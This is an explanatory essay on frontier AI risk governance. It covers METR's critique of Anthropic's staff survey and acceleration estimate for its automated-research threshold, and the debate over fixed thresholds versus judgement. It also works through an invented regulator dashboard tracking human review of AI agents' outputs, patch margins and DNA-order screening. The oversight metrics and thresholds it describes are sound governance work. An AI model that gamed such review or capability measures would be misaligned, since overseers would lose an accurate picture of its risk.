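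METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

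Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In the first version of its review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from the updated version of its review.

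METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five staff it followed up with, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers can only make the result less worrying. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

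The sample was small, regardless of how the question was worded. Even if the 15 respondents had been a random sample of staff and had all independently said no, up to 18 per cent of staff could still have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence. A larger survey would measure staff opinions more precisely but would not make those opinions more accurate. METR doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its own trials had shown how difficult that is.

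METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended that Anthropic give an answer such as "below 1 per cent", survey more people and track leading indicators such as the efficiency of algorithms. It also pointed out that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could greatly accelerate progress while people still chose the direction of research, a case the current threshold covers.

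### A ratio of 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was its first under the rewritten threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence because the models had saturated its best task-based tests.

The main evidence was now the pace of progress. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

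In its review of the report, published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and it calculated from figures in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

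No available measure is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's separate estimate of 1.9 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio has about a 40 per cent chance of being above 2.

The choice of baseline adds to the doubt. METR compared recent progress with an earlier average, but the policy also requires comparing it with the fastest extended period. If progress averaged 10 points a year but reached 12 in the fastest period, a current pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest.

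Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. This does not directly contradict the majority view among the researchers, who were judging the position in July. Her reading gives more weight to METR's finding that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that finding.

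Zinner uses successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale to trace how the company's position changed over 15 days. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

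The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it observes. This is sensible for an early warning, since test scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished. If progress was 1.97 times as fast in July and still accelerating, Anthropic had little reason to wait until it measured a full doubling.

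But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

The declaration's requirements are also unclear, and Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy requires external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If only future models will cross it, perhaps no current model counts as highly capable and the declaration does not yet require any external review. Bank regulators' formula, by contrast, gives a capital requirement for each reading.

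### Fixed numbers, judgement and estimated risk

The case for fixed numbers is that they bind a company and let others check whether it has complied. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay hardly mattered, but people could identify it because Anthropic had set a specific deadline rather than promising to test "regularly".

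Fixed numbers also go out of date. The checkpoint of 2-to-8-hour tasks was useful while models failed them, but it cannot distinguish between models that all pass. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, so a replacement might not last long either. For this reason, Anthropic argues that it cannot specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It would rather require developers to make a strong case for safety, though it concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong case.

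Stelling and colleagues found that this flexibility makes companies' decisions hard to predict. Most policies leave major actions like pausing development to the company's discretion, and some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic essentially concedes some of his objections in its August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

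Even with a numerical threshold, someone has to decide how much proof to require. Given the uncertainty in METR's estimate, a company that waited until it was 95 per cent sure that progress had doubled would act at a measured ratio of about 2.6. One that acted as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling with 95 per cent confidence would act at about 1.5. The standard of proof therefore matters more than whether the threshold is 1.9 or 2.1, but Anthropic's wording does not state one for the doubling itself. As with bank capital, the choice depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed doublings.

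Thresholds based on estimated risk are sounder in principle, because risk is what people care about. A capability that is dangerous in a widely available model may be harmless in one that only ten trusted researchers use. An explicit risk tolerance also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. But the estimates are extremely uncertain. In the earlier example, if the estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate and the share that gets past the safeguards could each be off by a factor of three, the estimated number of attacks could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction.

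In the approach of Campos and others, a company uses its risk model once to choose the capability level and the matching safeguard, and then checks those two measurements instead of recalculating the risk for every decision. The levels will still be rough, but outsiders can see how the company chose them and whether it kept to them.

Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards. A fixed number works well for starting a process, such as an external review within 30 days whenever the measured pace passes 1.5 times the baseline. A false alarm would take up a few weeks of reviewers' time, and a company could not avoid the review by arguing about what the number meant. Deciding which safeguards to add would still require judgement.

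### Who should decide

Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the extra risk small.

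This is more detailed than most companies' arrangements. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having a senior officer responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. The executives who decide whether a threshold has been crossed have the best information, but they are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and declaring it crossed can bring costs, delays and public criticism.

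Outside reviewers have less reason to favour the company, but they depend on it for access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's first review but did not. For the November review, METR's agreement limited the company to redactions that METR could disclose. Cotra wants reviewers to publish their evidence partly so that other scientists can judge the reviewers. Without that evidence, the public has to choose between the company's opinion and the reviewer's.

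An outside body should therefore decide whether a company has crossed a threshold, using evidence the company must provide. The company can still choose how to meet the required level of safety, since its engineers know the systems best. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

Existing law leaves most of the decision with companies. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. But the developers themselves define measurable levels of risk in advance and judge whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear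 what counts as a violation. A company faces less risk of such a fine if its framework promises little.

Three proposals in the US Congress would give government more of the decision, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, the evaluators would need an agreed baseline and standard of proof, and Anthropic and METR have not yet settled these even for one company.

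## A paired dashboard built step by step

Suppose a national AI regulator meets every three months to decide whether developers may release more capable models on the existing terms or must first accept stricter ones. It wants a dashboard with three pairs of indicators, covering human review of AI agents' work, the repair of software flaws, and protection against biological attacks. The regulator and all figures below without a named source are invented.

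Naming the decision first keeps the dashboard small. Globaïa's headline numbers include the cost of training one model, but a rise in that cost would not change the terms of a release, so the regulator leaves it out.

### From a decision to indicators

The next step is to write down how each kind of harm could come about:

- Agents produce more code and analysis than people can check, and a serious defect reaches a hospital or a bank.
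- Attackers use AI to turn a newly disclosed software flaw into a working attack, and break into computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix.
- Someone with little training uses a model to plan an attack with a virus, orders the DNA, and receives it because the seller's screening misses the order.

Each path contains a point where a growing load meets a limited capacity, and the regulator puts its indicators there.

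| Pair | Load side, year 1 → year 2 | Margin side, year 1 → year 2 | Combined reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of agents' work | Outputs needing review each week: 10,000 → 40,000 | Adequate reviews each week: 8,000 → 24,000 | Coverage: 80% → 60% |
| Software repair | Days from disclosure to attack: 30 → 5 | Days from disclosure to patch: 20 → 10 | Margin: 10 days → −5 days |
| Biological risk | Expert questions that AI answers correctly: 50% → 75% | Decoy orders for dangerous DNA that sellers catch: 60% → 70% | None |

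Writing out the paths also exposes assumptions that need evidence, such as the assumption in the software-flaw path that AI helps attackers move faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out a flaw from its fix.

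Other evidence points to a smaller effect so far. The security company Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to discover, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws. Neither figure is conclusive, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. But the size of AI's effect matters for the regulator's choice of action, because holding back a new model will not slow attacks down if something other than AI is speeding them up.

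### Review of agents' work

Adequate reviews triple between the two years, but the number of outputs grows fourfold, so coverage falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The number of outputs without an adequate review rises eightfold, from 2,000 to 16,000 a week. A chart showing only the number of adequate reviews would make this look like a success.

To set a threshold, the regulator has to say how much harm it will accept. Suppose one in every 1,000 outputs without an adequate review causes a serious failure, and the regulator accepts at most 10 such failures a week. The limit is then 10,000 of these outputs a week, which gives

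lowest acceptable coverage = 1 − 10,000 / outputs needing review

Coverage must be at least 75 per cent at 40,000 outputs and at least 90 per cent at 100,000. A fixed percentage would become too lenient as agents did more work, so the regulator sets its threshold on the number of inadequately reviewed outputs and shows coverage beside it.

The figures also depend on what counts as adequate. Suppose companies log 10,000 reviews a week in the first year and 30,000 in the second. Each year an auditor rechecks a random sample of 400 and finds 320 of them adequate, which gives the totals of 8,000 and 24,000 adequate reviews. The 95 per cent confidence interval for coverage is then about 76 to 84 per cent in the first year and 57 to 63 per cent in the second, so the fall is much too large to be a sampling error. An auditor who became more lenient would be a bigger problem, so the auditor should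 recheck a few first-year reviews as part of the second year's sample to check that the standard has not changed.

The closest match for real data is the metric that tracks defects by level of review. Chan and colleagues consider it the most demanding of their oversight metrics for a company to set up, and suggest starting with how researchers spend their time, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI may do without approval. The regulator could ask for these right away, but it could not calculate coverage from them. To do that, it needs companies to count the outputs that require review and to agree on what an adequate review is.

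Software repair is a real case of the same pattern. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses the security company Qualys's patching records for flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be exploited by attackers. Each flaw is counted once for every machine it affects. In 2025, organisations made 63.7 million repairs before CISA had listed the flaw, 30 per cent more than in 2024. But the total needing repair grew by 78 per cent, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, so the share repaired before listing fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent.

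### Software repair

For software, the margin is the time attackers need minus the time defenders need:

margin = days from disclosure to attack − days from disclosure to patch

The safety margin falls from 30 − 20 = 10 days to 5 − 10 = −5 days, even though defenders patch twice as fast as before.

A margin of 10 days still leaves many systems exposed, because the time to patch is a median and half of systems take longer. By the earlier formula for patching speed, 35 per cent of systems were still exposed when attacks began in the first year and 71 per cent in the second. A margin of zero leaves half of systems exposed, so the dashboard should show the exposed share as well as the margin.

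The errors on the two sides add up. If each time in the second year could be off by three days, the margin could be anywhere from −11 to 1. If those three days are 95 per cent confidence limits and the errors are independent, the margin's interval narrows to about −9 to −1. In that case, the regulator can be fairly sure that defenders are behind, but not by how much.

Many of the real figures that security companies publish are measured in days. VulnCheck puts the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Pogorelec reports an average of three days for severe flaws in the third quarter. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports the security company Mandiant's estimated average of minus seven days, which is negative because attacks often start before a patch exists.

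On the repair side, CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's data. Abbasi gives nine days, and *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days, based on February 2026 data that Moody's warns may be out of date.

| Source | What it measures | Clock starts at | Days |
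|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Attack (median), 495 exploited flaws of any age | Publication | 80 |
| Rapid7, in Pogorelec | Attack (average), 43 newly exploited severe flaws | Disclosure | 3 |
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Attack (average) | Release of the patch | −7 |
| Verizon, in CyberScoop | Full patch (median) | Detection | 43 |
| Moody's, in Poireault | Patch (median), known exploited flaws | Disclosure | 87 |
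| Qualys, in Abbasi | Closure (median) | Detection | 9 |

Subtracting Verizon's 43 days from VulnCheck's 80 would show defenders with 37 days to spare, while subtracting Moody's 87 from Rapid7's three would show them 84 days late. Both sides must therefore count from the same event and cover the same flaws, as well as use the same unit.

Much of the difference between VulnCheck and Rapid7 comes from which flaws each chose. Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, attackers exploited 116 by the day of publication and another 75 within a month. They exploited 148 only after more than a year, which raises the median. Faster patching could not have prevented the first attacks on the 116.

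The choice of average can even determine whether the margin is positive or negative. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports another Rapid7 series for 2025, the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list. The median was 5 days and the mean was 28.5. If patching took 10 days, the margin would be −5 days using the median and 18.5 days using the mean.

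CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the date of first exploitation is often secret, or known only to the month or quarter. Dates that imprecise can be off by several weeks, which is more than the whole margin in the example.

The regulator needs a series that tracks both attacks and patching for the same flaws. For each flaw that attackers exploit, it would give the share of affected systems still unpatched on the day of the first known attack. Qualys has the patching records and VulnCheck has the attack dates, so the regulator could ask them to combine the two.

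This pair does have a real trigger, a June 2026 order in which CISA (2026) required US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly but let them defer others. If a flaw meets all four of the order's risk criteria, agencies must fix it within three days and check for signs of a break-in, according to CyberScoop. The criteria include whether attackers already exploit the flaw and whether they can automate the attack. An agency that just met the deadline would have a margin of about zero against Rapid7's three-day average, so the check for a break-in matters as much as the patch.

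### Biological risk

The dashboard shows the two indicators for biological risk on separate charts, each with its own threshold. Both are percentages, but one is a share of exam questions and the other a share of DNA orders, so the difference between them is meaningless. Subtracting them would give 10 points in the first year and −5 in the second, the same numbers as for software repair. However, a harder set of exam questions would improve this "margin" without making anyone safer.

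Sellers miss 40 per cent of decoy orders in the first year and 30 per cent in the second, a fall of a quarter. Assuming real orders resemble the decoys and other conditions stay the same, the overall risk falls only if AI raises an attacker's chance of success at the other steps by less than a third. The question score does not show whether the increase is that small. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites an international expert report's finding that AI evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

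This pair has the least real data. Tests of knowledge useful for making weapons could supply the load side, and Gray Swan's rates of biological misuse could supply a second margin series. The regulator would still need decoy orders on a fixed schedule and laboratory trials that measure how much each new generation of models helps novices. It should publish only the overall result of the decoy tests, because results for each seller would show attackers where to order.

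### Thresholds and actions

Each threshold needs an action and someone responsible for carrying it out.

| Indicator | Warning | Trigger | Year 2 | Action at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs without adequate review, per week | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 | Companies give agents no new permissions |
| Systems exposed when attacks begin | 25% | 50% | 71% | Developers give software makers new models 60 days before general release |
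| Expert biology questions answered | 60% | 70% | 75% | Developers limit detailed help to approved laboratories |
| Decoy DNA orders caught | Below 95% | Below 90% | 70% | The regulator inspects DNA sellers |

A warning leads only to a closer look, such as a larger audit sample. The regulator acts on the central estimate and lifts a measure only after the indicator has stayed on the safe side of the warning level for two quarters. Otherwise, a reading that hovered around the trigger would switch the measure on and off.

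The first year's readings already warrant action. Sellers caught only 60 per cent of decoy orders, and the share of exposed systems, at 35 per cent, was above the warning level, although the margin was still positive.

### What an average would hide

The regulator's minister might ask for a single number. Suppose the staff give each of the dashboard's three areas a margin score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. These scores are also invented, and calculating real ones would require arbitrary choices of scale. In the first year, all three areas score 0.6. In the second, two rise to 0.9 and the third falls to 0.2.

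| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Verdict with equal weights | Weight on the weak score at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.67 | Safer | Above 43% |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | Less safe | Below 27% |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.20 | Less safe | Never |

The flip points are calculated with the remaining weight split equally between the two strong scores. If *w* is the weight on the weak score, the arithmetic mean in the second year is 0.9 − 0.7*w*, which equals 0.6 when *w* is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The geometric mean is 0.9^(1−*w*) × 0.2^*w*, which equals 0.6 when *w* is about 27 per cent. For weights between 27 and 43 per cent, including the equal weighting of 33 per cent, the arithmetic mean is above 0.6 and the geometric mean is below it.

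With equal weights, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.60 even if the third score fell to zero. The geometric mean is stricter, but it would also show no decline as long as the third score stayed at about 0.27 or above.

The minimum suits this regulator best, because a failure in any one area could cause a disaster and good code review does nothing to stop a virus. However, the minimum would not change if the two strong scores also fell to 0.2. The minister should therefore get the lowest score, the name of the area it comes from, and the number of indicators past their triggers.

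### Missing data and worn-out indicators

A blank on a dashboard can mean that nobody collects the figure, that a company is withholding it, or that it is not due yet. The regulator should mark these cases differently and date every reading. It should also label any old value it carries forward, because an unlabeled one would look like evidence that nothing had changed.

A decision is often possible even when some figures are missing. Suppose companies that produce 32,000 of the 40,000 weekly outputs report coverage of 60 per cent, and the company that produces the other 8,000 reports nothing. The reporting companies have 12,800 outputs without an adequate review, so the total is between 12,800 and 20,800, which is above the trigger of 10,000.

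If the reporting companies had 80 per cent coverage instead, the total would lie between 6,400 and 14,400, and the result would depend on the silent company's coverage. The regulator should then count all 8,000 of that company's outputs as unreviewed until it reports. Otherwise, a company with poor coverage would gain by staying silent.

Recent figures can also be incomplete, for example because some AI incidents have not been disclosed yet. VulnCheck shades the parts of its charts where counts will probably grow. A dashboard should do the same and leave those periods out of its trend.

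Indicators also stop tracking progress once models score near the top of the test. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability. The regulator's biology questions will eventually have the same problem, so it should decide in advance when to retire them, for example once the best model has scored above 90 per cent in two successive rounds. If a harder test replaced them immediately, the line might drop from 92 to 30 per cent, as if AI had become less capable. The regulator should therefore run both tests for at least two rounds, as price statisticians do when they replace an old basket of goods with a new one. It should keep the old series on the site with its end date, and keep any action that the series triggered in force until the new test has its own threshold.

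Margin indicators can saturate too. Once every company has published a safety policy, a count of policies can no longer improve, so the regulator should replace it with a measure of whether companies follow their policies.

### Who computes, audits and revises

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows what can happen when an organisation's leaders can influence its figures. For 17 years it measured how regulation affected the cost of doing business in different countries, and governments cared about their rank. In June 2020, irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions were reported internally. The Bank paused the next edition, ordered reviews and audits, and ended the report in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

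The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank's board, found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* (Gold, 2021) reports the investigation's finding that the Bank's former chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had applied "pressure" to have China ranked more favourably. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), national governments pressed Bank insiders, who in turn pressed the researchers into changing their findings.

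The pressure thus reached the researchers through their own institution, so keeping outsiders away from the data would not have been enough. The pressure also took a long time to come to light. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) records that the 2018 edition appeared in October 2017, 32 months before the internal report.

An AI regulator would face similar pressure, since its dashboard could delay a product worth billions. With the geometric mean above, cutting the weight on the weak score from 30 to 25 per cent would be enough to turn a fall to 0.57 into a rise to 0.62. The regulator should therefore fix its weights, thresholds and definitions before the quarter's data arrive, and neither its head nor the minister should see the results before publication.

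Different people should compute, audit and revise the figures. A statistical team calculates them with public code. An auditor whom the team neither chooses nor pays checks a sample against the original records. A panel considers changes to the method once a year. Every change to a past figure goes into a public log with the old value, the new value, the reason and the name of whoever asked for it. The data and the method need separate checks, because a sound formula applied to altered data still gives a false result. The World Bank lists its internal audit of the *Doing Business* data separately from an external review of the methodology.

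Data suppliers have interests too. AI companies would provide most of the figures on review. Abbasi concludes that more staff cannot close the patching gap and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. VulnCheck, which sells information about the flaws attackers exploit, considers the danger from AI-assisted discovery overhyped so far. Both may be right, but the regulator should not rely on either alone.

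Some data will have to stay confidential and may appear only as industry-wide totals, an option that Chan and colleagues raise. Totals protect trade secrets, but they can hide the company with the lowest coverage. Coverage of 60 per cent could mean that every company reviews 60 per cent of its outputs, or that most review 75 per cent while a company with a fifth of the outputs reviews none. The auditor should see each company's figures, and the dashboard should publish the lowest company's coverage beside the total, leaving the company unnamed if necessary.

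The regulator should also deposit its data and code with another institution, such as a national archive. If a scandal or a change of government closed the dashboard, someone else could then check the old figures and continue the series.
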